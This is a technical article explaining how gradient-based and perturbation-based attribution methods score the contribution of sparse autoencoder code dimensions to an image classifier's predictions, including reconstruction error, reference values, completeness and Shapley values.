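# Gradient and Perturbation Methods for Attributing an Image Classifier's Prediction to Sparse Autoencoder Dimensions

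## Sparse codes in an image classifier and what it means to attribute a prediction to them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixels and returns a score for each class it has learned to recognise, such as "golf ball" or "Boeing 747". To produce these scores, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which people find hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, shallow network that converts the activations at one layer into a longer list, called a code. Most entries in the code are zero, and many of the others correspond to something a person can name, such as landing gear or a patch of grass. An attribution method scores how much each entry contributed to one prediction.

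Saliency, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients compute these scores from derivatives of the output. Feature ablation, LIME, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling change the code, rerun the rest of the classifier and record how the output changes. All seven methods analyze a function that maps the code to a single number. Several choices in defining this function determine what a score can mean, whichever method is used.

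### From pixels to class scores

A classifier computes in layers, each of which takes numbers from the layer before and passes on new ones. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, fine-tuned a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny to tell 70 families of aircraft apart. The last feature stage of that network produces a 7 × 7 grid laid over the picture, with a vector of 768 numbers at each of the 49 positions. The next step averages the 49 vectors into one. The classifier's final layers turn the average into one number per class, the class's logit, and the softmax function converts the logits $y_1, y_2, \dots$ into probabilities that sum to one:

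$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and keeps one vector for each patch, plus an extra vector, the class token, that gathers information from the whole image. At every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each vector using information from all the others. The common ViT-B/16 model uses a 14 × 14 grid of patches, so with the class token it has 197 vectors of width 768 at each of its 12 layers.

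Each of the 768 entries is a neuron. Many neurons respond to more than one visual property, which makes a prediction harder to break down. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that fires for many different, unrelated features. In InceptionV1, an older convolutional classifier, such neurons become more common with depth, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). This complicates attribution because the deep layers are closest to the class scores. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

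### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE swaps a short, crowded vector for a long, mostly empty one. Let $a$ be an activation vector and $z$ its code. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form, in which an encoder computes the code and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(a - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat a = Dz + b$$

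$W$ and $D$ are learned matrices, $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises $\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalises large codes, which pushes most entries of $z$ to exactly zero. A popular variant replaces the penalty with a TopK function, which keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero.

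One entry of $z$ is a code dimension, though many papers call it a latent or a feature. It is active when its value is not zero for the image at hand. Each dimension owns a column $d_i$ of $D$, its decoder direction, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum over the active dimensions alone:

$$\hat a = b + \sum_{i\,:\,z_i \neq 0} z_i\, d_i$$

Some sparse codes can have negative entries. The TopK version in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) allows them because it keeps the entries with the largest absolute value, whereas *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) applies ReLU before TopK, so every entry is zero or positive. The sign matters when interpreting a score because a negative entry pushes the activation away from its decoder direction. A dimension can therefore support a class by being negative.

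*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduces PatchSAE, which expands each 768-number vector of a ViT-B/16 into a code with 64 times as many dimensions, or 49,152. About 149 of them are active in a typical vector. When Lim and colleagues list which dimensions an image uses, they count only values above a small threshold of 0.2. Sharma's SAE on the aircraft classifier expands vectors of the same width into 8,192 dimensions.

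The best evidence on image models suggests that SAE dimensions are easier to interpret than neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters judged 640 visualisations per layer without knowing which showed a neuron and which a dimension of a TopK SAE. Both the researchers and 16 participants from outside the field found the SAE dimensions more interpretable at every layer. However, Sharma picked eight dimensions from the aircraft SAE because they looked meaningful, and none of them fired cleanly on a single part. The one for rear landing gear, for example, also responded to engines.

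### The prediction as a function of the code

Cut the classifier at the layer where the SAE sits, and let $g$ be everything after the cut, the downstream network, up to the one output of interest. The original prediction is $g(a)$. Feeding $g$ the reconstruction instead gives a function of the code:

$$F(z) = g(Dz + b)$$

This step predates the recent work on SAEs for image models. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) used the same composition for several ways of factorising activations, including SAEs. Fel, Boutin and colleagues pointed out that scoring a concept's importance then becomes an ordinary attribution problem, with concepts instead of pixels as the inputs.

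The trouble is that $F(z)$ and $g(a)$ are not equal. The SAE fails to rebuild part of the activation, the reconstruction error $e = a - \hat a$, and $F$ ignores it. Scores computed on $F$ therefore explain a slightly different classifier, one that runs on reconstructions. The usual repair is to compute $e$ once for the image and add it back as a constant:

$$F_e(z) = g(Dz + b + e)$$

At the image's own code, this equals $g(a)$ exactly. To intervene on vision transformers this way, Stevens and colleagues encode the activation, store the error, edit the code, decode it, add the error back and compare the outputs. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, gets the same effect in a language model, GPT-2 Small, with a splice that leaves the forward computation unchanged while derivatives flow through the SAE's decoder.

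$F_e$ explains the right output, but it does not explain all of it. Whatever class evidence sits in $e$ stays switched on in every run, including the run in which all the code dimensions are off, and no dimension gets credit for it. A linear downstream network makes the gap visible. If the logit is $w \cdot a$ for some weight vector $w$, then

$$w \cdot a = w \cdot b + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

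Here each dimension contributes the same amount under $F$ and $F_e$, and the two versions differ only by the constant $w \cdot e$. With a non-linear $g$, the error can also change the dimensions' own scores, because it changes the input to $g$. A third option is to treat the error as one more input with its own score, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* does. A large error score indicates that the prediction depends on something the SAE did not capture.

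SAEs vary widely in how much of the variance in a model's activations they capture. Sharma's reconstruction captures 99.78% for the aircraft classifier. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports between 68% and 83%, depending on the layer, for TopK SAEs with 64 active dimensions on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports roughly 67% to 77% with about 20 active dimensions on a larger CLIP model. Zhu and Luo use one SAE for three vision models and capture only about 60%.

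Losing variance in the reconstruction does not necessarily lower accuracy, because the downstream network may not use what was lost. Lim and colleagues attached PatchSAE to the second-to-last layer of a CLIP ViT-B/16 and classified ImageNet photographs by comparing each image's final vector with a text vector for each class name. Accuracy was 68.25% for the model alone and 64.82% with the SAE in place and every dimension left on. The drop was of the same order in mammography. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained a ReLU SAE with 16,384 dimensions on the 2,048-wide final layer of an EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network inside a breast-imaging model called Mammo-CLIP. When the task was to detect masses or suspicious calcifications, using reconstructions lowered the AUC-ROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by less than 2%.

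Averages like these are reassuring about $F$ in general but are weak evidence about any single image. An SAE that lowers accuracy by 3.5 percentage points changes the prediction on at least 3.5% of images, and for those images an attribution on $F$ explains a prediction that the original model did not make.

### The code as a free input

In both versions, the encoder runs only once, to compute the starting code $z$. An attribution method then treats $z$ as a free input whose entries it can vary one by one, without applying the ReLU or TopK threshold again.

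The derivative of $F$ with respect to dimension $i$ is $d_i \cdot \nabla g$, the effect of nudging the activation along the decoder direction. It can be large even when the image does not activate dimension $i$, in which case it describes what would happen if the dimension became active. A derivative taken back through the encoder would be zero at every inactive dimension, because ReLU is flat there. In a TopK code, when a method sets one of the $k$ surviving entries to zero, the next-ranked entry does not take its place, although it might if a change in the image had removed the first one.

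Editing an image changes many dimensions of $z$ at once, in combinations the encoder can produce. Varying $z$ freely is not limited to those combinations, and critics of both gradient and perturbation methods emphasize this.

### One code per image or one per patch

Some SAEs take a single vector per image as input. In *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025), this vector is either the average-pooled output of a ResNet-18 (a small convolutional classifier) or the class token of a ViT. The resulting pooled code has one value per dimension and no information about where in the image the evidence was. Attribution is simple because each dimension gets one score.

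PatchSAE, Mammo-SAE and Sharma's aircraft SAE encode every position separately, with the same encoder throughout. The code is then a table with a row for each position. For PatchSAE that comes to 197 × 49,152, or about 9.7 million entries per image, of which some 29,000 are active. Nobody wants an explanation that long, so the usual step is to add up the scores of each dimension over the positions $p$:

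$$\phi_i = \sum_p \phi_{p,i}$$

Summing a dimension's attributions over image positions preserves the total, but a dimension that supports the class in one corner of the image and opposes it in another may end up with a score near zero.

The alternative is to zero a dimension at every position at once. Sharma tried both methods on the aircraft classifier. Zeroing a dimension only at the position where it was strongest lowered the true class's logit by 0.007 on average, while zeroing it at all 49 positions lowered the logit by 0.098, fourteen times as much. Average pooling explains a good part of the gap, because it divides a change at one position by 49 before the final layers. If only averaging and a linear layer follow the SAE, the effects of zeroing each position separately add up exactly to the effect of zeroing them all together. If attention or another non-linear step also follows,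 they may not, and the two procedures can rank dimensions differently.

### What an attribution has to specify

An attribution gives each code dimension a score, $\phi_i$, for how much it contributed to a chosen output on a given image. This differs from a list of the most active dimensions, because a dimension can be active without affecting the output. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photographed on a lawn, where a "grass" concept may be essential for describing the activation but contribute nothing to the prediction "St Bernard". In the PatchSAE experiments, Lim and colleagues rank dimensions by how often they are active in images of a class, and in the Mammo-SAE experiments, Nakka ranks them by mean activation. Both then keep only the top $k$ dimensions, or switch those $k$ off, and measure the effect on performance. This intervention is a causal test, but the ranking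 used to choose the dimensions measures only their activity, so it is not an attribution.

Measuring a dimension's contribution requires a value that represents its absence. This is the reference value, often called the baseline, and $z'$ denotes the code with every dimension at its reference value. Sharma and Nakka use zero. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses each dimension's median over the dataset, which is also zero for any dimension that is inactive more than half the time. In a non-negative code, the dataset mean is above zero for every dimension that is ever active, so using it as the reference can give an inactive dimension a score because its value is below the mean.

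Given a reference, one can ask whether the scores account for the whole change in the output. Completeness is the property that they do:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = F(z) - F(z')$$

If the logit is 12 at the image's code and 3 at the reference, complete scores sum to 9. Only some of the seven methods guarantee this. Scores can be complete and still be wrong about which dimensions mattered, since there are endless ways to divide the 9 and most of them are wrong. Completeness also covers only the change in output between the two codes. Under $F_e$ with zeros as reference, the starting output is $g(b + e)$, which already includes the error's share. In work on circuits, which are small subnetworks responsible for a behaviour, "completeness" instead refers to how much of the output remains when the circuit is removed.

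Finally, we need to choose which output to attribute. The obvious choices are the class's logit and its probability, and the same intervention can change them by very different amounts. When Sharma zeroed a dimension everywhere, the logit fell by 0.098 but the probability fell by less than 0.001. Softmax flattens out when the classifier is confident, so at a probability of 0.999, a fall of 0.098 in the logit lowers the probability by only about 0.0001. If we attribute the probability, nearly every dimension in a confident prediction looks irrelevant.

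The logit is also an imperfect measure, because a dimension can raise it without favouring the class over its rivals. Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* removes this effect by subtracting the mean logit over all classes. Sharma also reports the margin over the strongest competing class, which fell by 0.113. The margin is closer to what people usually want to know, which is why the model predicted one class rather than another, but it depends on which class came second.

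### Which pixels make a dimension fire

A related task uses several of the same methods to attribute a code dimension's value to pixels or patches, rather than attributing the class score to code dimensions. Flovik's Grad-FAM maps do this for SALVE, where one dimension's map highlights the surface texture of a golf ball and others highlight parts of the club. Here the attribution does pass through the encoder and every classifier layer before it, but it does not involve the downstream network.

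Attributing a code to parts of the image and attributing a class prediction to the code need separate evidence. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, compared plain gradients, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and a propagation method called AttnLRP on SAE dimensions from a CLIP ViT-L/14, and AttnLRP located the responsible patches best. That ranking concerns the first task and does not carry over to the second. Their examples also show that a correct attribution to a dimension can still mislead a reader who infers its meaning from the patch where it is most active. One dimension, which they labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare background, although the evidence driving it was a spill of pills elsewhere in the picture, and it fired only when a frowning face was also present. In layer 22, about 14% of the dimensions they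 inspected were similarly most active away from the patches that drove them.

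## The case for gradient methods: saliency, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients

Training a neural network requires the derivative of one number, the loss, with respect to millions of weights. Deep-learning software computes these derivatives in a backward pass, which starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer. Gradient attribution uses the same procedure to find how the chosen output depends on the code. One backward pass gives the derivative of $F$ with respect to every code dimension, however many there are.

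The pass only has to go back as far as the layer where the SAE sits. There it produces $\nabla g$, a vector as wide as the activation, and multiplying by the transposed decoder gives all the derivatives:

$$\nabla F(z) = D^\top \nabla g$$

In PatchSAE, one matrix multiplication turns 768 numbers per position into 49,152. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) uses this shortcut on Gemma language models. Its code adds a vector of zeros to the activations at each layer, differentiates the output with respect to those zeros, and only then runs the SAE encoder to compute each dimension's effect. The model runs as usual, so the derivatives are taken at the original activations. The scores are therefore for $F_e$, the version with the reconstruction error added back.

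The splice Elimadi uses on GPT-2 Small gets the same result by feeding the model $a + \hat a - \mathrm{sg}(\hat a)$, where $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) marks a copy of $\hat a$ that the software treats as a constant.

Advocates of gradient methods value how little computation they need. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that gradient methods take one or a few passes through the model, while perturbation methods take at least one run per feature. Gradient methods also have no sampling noise. The same image, output and reference value always give the same scores, so a difference in scores between two images cannot come from random sampling.

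### Saliency

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced saliency maps for pixels, using a linear classifier as the starting point. If the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of a pixel's weight measures how much that pixel matters. Near a given image, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates a deep network by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel values. The saliency of a pixel is the size of its derivative.

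For a code, the saliency of dimension $i$ is the size of the derivative along its decoder direction:

$$\phi_i^{\text{sal}} = \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\right| = |d_i \cdot \nabla g|$$

This score depends on $z_i$ only through the point at which we evaluate $\nabla g$, so inactive dimensions can score as highly as active ones. In PatchSAE, inactive dimensions outnumber active ones by more than 300 to 1, and they can fill the top of the ranking.

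The extreme case is a dictionary placed just before a linear final layer with weights $w$. Fel and colleagues show that the derivative is then $w \cdot d_i$, which does not depend on the code. A concept's saliency score for a given class is therefore the same for every image, whether or not the image contains the concept.

These scores measure sensitivity rather than contribution. Simonyan and colleagues interpreted high-saliency pixels as those that need to change least to affect the class score most. For a code, saliency picks out the dimensions that would change the output fastest if they appeared or grew a little. Suppose the aircraft classifier gets a plane wrong and an inactive landing-gear dimension has a large derivative. This suggests that visible wheels might have changed the answer, which is useful to know, but landing gear played no part in the actual prediction.

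Saliency takes the absolute value of the derivative, which affects how we should read its ranking. In a non-negative code, an inactive dimension can only increase, so a positive derivative means that activating it would raise the class score, and a negative one means that activating it would lower the score. The absolute value removes this distinction. Fel and colleagues keep the sign, and many implementations offer both signed and absolute versions.

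The second is the length of the decoder directions. If we double $d_i$ and halve $z_i$, the reconstruction stays the same but the saliency of dimension $i$ doubles. Comparing dimensions by saliency makes sense only if their decoder directions have the same length, which many SAEs enforce by using unit vectors. Even then, a one-unit step may be small for a dimension that often reaches 20 and large for one that never exceeds 0.5.

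### The same derivative in TCAV

Researchers were differentiating class scores along directions in activation space years before they applied SAEs to image classifiers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. The user collects example images of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of random images. The vector perpendicular to the boundary is the concept activation vector $v$. The sensitivity of a class to the concept is the directional derivative

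$$S(a) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g(a + \epsilon v) - g(a)}{\epsilon} = v \cdot \nabla g(a)$$

Replacing $v$ with $d_i$ gives signed saliency, as Fel and colleagues point out. TCAV needs a person to choose each concept and find examples of it, whereas an SAE learns thousands of directions without labels.

TCAV then summarises a whole class with a score, which is the proportion of the class's images for which the derivative is positive (*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, 2025). According to *α-TCAV* (2026), a score near 1 indicates a mostly positive influence, 0.5 a neutral one and 0 a mostly negative one. The score doesn't account for the derivative's size, so a concept with a tiny positive derivative on every image scores 1.

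TCAV scores also vary with the random images used to train $v$, so the official implementation averages over several runs. A trained SAE's decoder directions are fixed, so its saliency scores are repeatable. But a second SAE trained from a different random start may learn different directions, which repeating the backward pass on the first SAE will not show.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) objected that TCAV replaces all the later layers with a linear approximation. Its alternative moves the activation a finite distance towards the concept and measures the change in the output, which picks up non-linear effects that the derivative misses. The same objection applies to saliency on SAE codes.

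### Input-times-gradient

To find out what a dimension contributed, we would like to compare the output with the dimension on and with it off. Let $z_{-i}$ be the code with entry $i$ set to zero and everything else unchanged. A first-order Taylor expansion around the actual code gives

$$F(z_{-i}) \approx F(z) + (0 - z_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}$$

Rearranging gives an estimate of how much the output would fall:

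$$F(z) - F(z_{-i}) \approx z_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i} = \phi_i^{\text{I×G}}$$

This method, input-times-gradient, needs one more multiplication per dimension than saliency. It fixes the problem with inactive dimensions, because the product is zero whenever $z_i = 0$, however large the derivative is. The estimate is also exact for those dimensions, since setting $z_i$ to zero has no effect when it is already zero. The length of the decoder directions no longer matters either, because doubling $d_i$ and halving $z_i$ leaves the product unchanged.

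In research on language models, the same calculation is called attribution patching. It approximates activation patching, a common experiment in which the researcher runs the model on one prompt, overwrites a single activation with its value from a second prompt and records how the output changes. Each activation tested this way needs its own run. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating the result by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which requires only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the activations in the model.

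Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied attribution patching to ReLU SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model. When they had only a single input and no second prompt to compare it with, they used zero as the reference value. They define a dimension's effect as the output after the change minus the output before it, so their estimate is

$$(0 - z_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i} = -z_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}$$

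This is input-times-gradient with the sign reversed. A dimension that supports the class gets a negative number, because removing it makes the output fall. Using zero as the reference also avoids the need for a second forward pass.

The best reason to expect the method to work on SAE codes is that a first-order estimate has less error when the change is small. Removing one code dimension is a small change, because it is usually one of dozens or hundreds of terms in an activation. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces of a language model's activations, such as the output of one attention head, but bad for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Marks and colleagues found that the estimates for SAE dimensions were accurate in most of Pythia-70M but too small in some of the earliest layers, where a change still has to pass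 through much of the network. An SAE near the end of an image classifier should therefore be an easier case, though this extrapolates from text to images.

Because the scores are linear, they are also easy to add up. Within a layer, the estimated effect of removing a group of dimensions is the sum of its members' scores, and the estimated effect of removing one dimension everywhere is the sum of its scores over all image positions. The true effects may not add up in this way.

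Input-times-gradient scores do not generally satisfy completeness. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) state that the method is complete only when the function is linear. But it is also complete when the downstream network consists only of linear and ReLU layers without offsets and the decoder offset $b$ is zero. Scaling the code then scales the output by the same factor, and Euler's theorem for such functions gives $\sum_i z_i\,\partial F/\partial z_i = F(z)$. Real classifiers have offsets, so the sum can be far from $F(z) - F(0)$.

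People who use first-order scores often claim only that they make a good shortlist. Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and suggests checking the highest-scoring activations with real patches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same advice for sparse codes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied attribution patching as a filter to run before activation patching on large language models, and identified two kinds of failure that produce false negatives. False negatives are the more serious errors in a shortlist, because follow-up experiments will catch a dimension that scored too high but won't include one that scored too low.

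First-order scores are still standard in the search for feature circuits. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) observes that the main methods for building graphs of SAE dimensions across layers use first-order approximations, on dimensions selected before any intervention. If a later layer has a TopK SAE, an intervention can also change which dimensions are in its top $k$, and the paper finds that these switches account for most of the change in that SAE's code. Attribution from a single SAE to a class score avoids this particular problem because there is no later SAE whose selected dimensions could change.

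### Integrated gradients

Saliency and input-times-gradient both rely on the derivative at one point, the image's own code. Integrated gradients averages the derivative over a route from the reference code $z'$ to the actual code $z$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the straight line

$$\gamma(\alpha) = z' + \alpha\,(z - z'), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

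and define the score of dimension $i$ as

$$\phi_i^{\text{IG}} = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha$$

These scores satisfy completeness. To prove it, let $h(\alpha) = F(\gamma(\alpha))$ be the output along the route, and apply the chain rule and then the fundamental theorem of calculus:

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (z_i - z'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)$$

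$$F(z) - F(z') = h(1) - h(0) = \int_0^1 h'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_i \phi_i^{\text{IG}}$$

The argument requires $F$ to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. The sharp corners in ReLU networks cause no problems in practice. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. When we attribute a logit, an integrated gradients score of 2 accounts for 2 units of the logit's total change, whereas a saliency of 2 is only a slope.

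Any smooth route between the same two codes gives complete scores, because the proof depends only on the endpoints, but different routes divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry. If $F$ treats two dimensions interchangeably, and they have equal values in both the actual and the reference code, they should get equal scores. The straight line is the only single path that always ensures this. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many paths can also satisfy their conditions, as Shapley values do, so the result singles out integrated gradients only among methods that use one path.

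Integrated gradients is also linear in the output, so the attribution of the margin between two classes equals the attribution of the first logit minus that of the second, provided that both use the same reference. Someone who has scored both logits can subtract the scores to explain why the model preferred one class to the other. Input-times-gradient and signed saliency are also linear in the output, but saliency with the absolute value is not.

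### Choosing and checking the number of steps

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a large network, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\phi_i^{\text{IG}} \approx (z_i - z'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

Each point needs a forward and a backward pass through the downstream network, and the backward pass computes the gradients for all dimensions at once. With $m = 1$ and a zero reference, the formula reduces to input-times-gradient. In their experiments on concepts in image classifiers, Fel and colleagues set $m = 30$ and used the trapezoid rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval and is usually more accurate than using the gradient at only one end.

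Approximating integrated gradients with a single-interval trapezoid rule requires gradients only at the start and end of the path. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu et al., 2024) uses this shortcut on language models, citing earlier evidence that it performs comparably to the longer sum when two prompts differ in one small, specific respect. The shortcut is riskier when comparing an image's code with a code of all zeros, because they differ in every active dimension.

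Completeness provides a test of whether $m$ is large enough. The scores should add up to approximately $F(z) - F(z')$, which takes two forward passes to compute, and if they don't, $m$ needs to be larger. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of this difference, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They were attributing to inputs such as pixels and word embeddings, so these figures are only a starting point for SAE codes.

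The test can also pass when individual scores are wrong, because an overestimate for one dimension can cancel an underestimate for another. Doubling $m$ and checking whether the individual scores change is a stricter test, and it also works when $F(z) - F(z')$ is close to zero and a percentage error means little.

### The codes along the way

With a zero reference, every code on the path has the form $\alpha z$, so all the active dimensions are at the same fraction of their final values. Halfway along, the code for a photograph of a plane on a runway has its landing gear, sky and tarmac dimensions all at half strength, and there may be no real image with this code.

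The codes are even more unusual near the start of the path. At $\alpha = 0.01$, every dimension whose final value is below 20 falls under the threshold of 0.2 that Lim and colleagues used to list the dimensions present in an image. The activation at this point is little more than the decoder offset. Under $F_e$, it also contains the full reconstruction error, which makes up more of the input closer to the reference.

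Sarpong and Commey describe the general problem that a straight path can leave the region covered by the training data, where training does not constrain the gradients. Integrated gradients still gives equal weight to every part of the path. Completeness does not solve this problem, since its proof holds whether or not the codes are realistic.

### What derivatives need and what they miss

All three methods require differentiating the downstream network, so they can't be used on a model that only returns class scores through an online service. This is less of a restriction for SAE attribution, because anyone who can read activations and feed edited ones back in usually has the weights too. It matters more when the available copy of the model supports only forward passes, or when a later step, such as rounding, has no useful derivative.

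A more serious weakness of saliency and input-times-gradient is that a derivative only describes how the output changes very close to one code. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, both methods give the input a score of zero, even though the input produced the whole increase. Integrated gradients gives it a score of 1 because it includes the gradients along the rising part.

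Softmax also goes flat in confident predictions, which shrinks every derivative of the probability. In terms of the logits $y_k$,

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_i} = p_c(1-p_c)\left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_i} - \sum_{k \ne c}\frac{p_k}{1-p_c}\,\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial z_i}\right)$$

The shrinking factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is the same for every dimension, so it doesn't change their ranking, which is the same as if we had attributed the margin between class $c$'s logit and a weighted average of the other classes' logits. If only the order matters, the tiny scores we get from attributing the probability of a confident prediction are therefore less of a problem than they seem. A flat region inside the network is worse because it can eliminate the derivatives for some dimensions but not others.

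Curvature causes a different error, because the first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays constant down to $z_i = 0$. The leading error is proportional to $z_i^2$, so the most active dimensions tend to have the least reliable scores. Integrated gradients accounts for curvature, but it changes all the dimensions together, so its score for a dimension need not equal the drop in the output when that dimension alone is set to zero. Integrating along one dimension at a time would recover that drop exactly, but it would require a separate series of gradients for each dimension, whereas a single rerun with the dimension set to zero gives the same number.

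## The case for perturbation methods: feature ablation, LIME, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling

Perturbation methods change the code, rerun the downstream network and record how the output changes. This gives scores based on the network's actual outputs, without assuming that its slope stays constant. They can therefore credit a dimension that has pushed the output onto a flat stretch, where the derivative with respect to that dimension is zero. They also need only forward passes, so the network doesn't have to be differentiable.

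Shapley sampling, LIME and KernelSHAP also have the advantage of changing several dimensions in a single run, which can reveal interactions, where the effect of one dimension depends on the value of another. Feature ablation changes one dimension at a time, so its results are the easiest of the four to interpret but also the most likely to be misleading.

### Feature ablation

Feature ablation sets one dimension to its reference value, leaves the others as they are and reruns the downstream network. If $z_{-i}$ is the changed code, the score is

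$$\phi_i^{\text{abl}} = F(z) - F(z_{-i})$$

A positive attribution score means that removing the dimension lowers the class score. With $F_e$, the attribution score measures an effect on the classifier's original prediction. With a zero reference, input-times-gradient estimates this attribution score.

When the SAE encodes each patch separately, we usually want to remove a dimension from every patch in the same run. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, lets users group input values so that they change together, as its documentation page *Feature Ablation* describes. It offers the same option for values inside a network, so a user can group each code dimension's values across all patches.

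Ablation gives misleading scores when one dimension can replace another. Suppose an aircraft's code has one dimension for wheels and another for the struts above them, and either is enough for the classifier to recognise the landing gear. Removing either one alone doesn't change the class score because the other is still there, so both dimensions score zero, even though removing both would lower the class score.

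The same thing may be happening in the aircraft classifier. Sharma found that zeroing a single selected dimension never changed the predicted class, but blurring the image patches those dimensions pointed to generally hurt the classifier more than blurring random patches. If the evidence for a concept is spread over several dimensions, as Sharma suggests it may be, zeroing one of them understates the concept's importance. The comparison doesn't prove this, because blurring a patch also destroys evidence unrelated to the selected dimension.

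We could look for replaceable dimensions by ablating them in pairs or triples, but a code with 149 active dimensions has 11,026 pairs and 540,274 triples. If we already suspect that certain dimensions represent the same concept, we can ablate them as a group, but the result then depends on whether we chose the right group.

Another idea is to add a single dimension to the reference code. This would credit both the wheels and the struts, but it fails for dimensions that only matter in combination. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a language model that judges film reviews. The word "not" is crucial in "not heartwarming or entertaining", but by itself it is neither positive nor negative, so it would score about zero.

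### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with both problems by averaging a dimension's effect over every possible set of other dimensions. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are code dimensions and the payoff is the change in the output.

Let $A$ be the set of dimensions we want to score and $n$ the number of them. For any subset $S$ of $A$, let $z_S$ be the code with the dimensions in $S$ at their actual values and all the others at their reference values, and let $v(S) = F(z_S)$. The marginal contribution of dimension $i$ to $S$ is how much the output rises when we add $i$. Its Shapley value is

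$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq A \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

If we add all $n$ dimensions one at a time in a random order, the fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the dimensions in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore $i$'s average contribution at the moment we add it. Chen and colleagues describe the same average in two steps, first averaging $i$'s contribution over all subsets of a given size and then averaging over the sizes. Subsets of 3 dimensions therefore count as much in total as subsets of 70, although there are far fewer of them.

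In the landing-gear example, whichever of the two dimensions comes first gets the credit. Each comes first in half of the orders, so they split the credit for their joint effect equally. Two dimensions that work only in combination also split it equally, because then whichever comes second gets the credit. The Shapley values reflect the effect in both cases, but we cannot distinguish the two cases from the scores alone.

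The main theoretical argument for Shapley values is that no other scores have a certain set of properties. Chen and colleagues list three:

- Completeness: the scores sum to $v(A) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two dimensions that always have the same effect when added to the same subset get equal scores.
- Monotonicity: if dimension $i$ contributes at least as much to every subset in one model as in another, its score in the first model is at least as high.

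In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove a similar theorem from completeness, monotonicity (which they call consistency) and the requirement that features missing from the input score zero.

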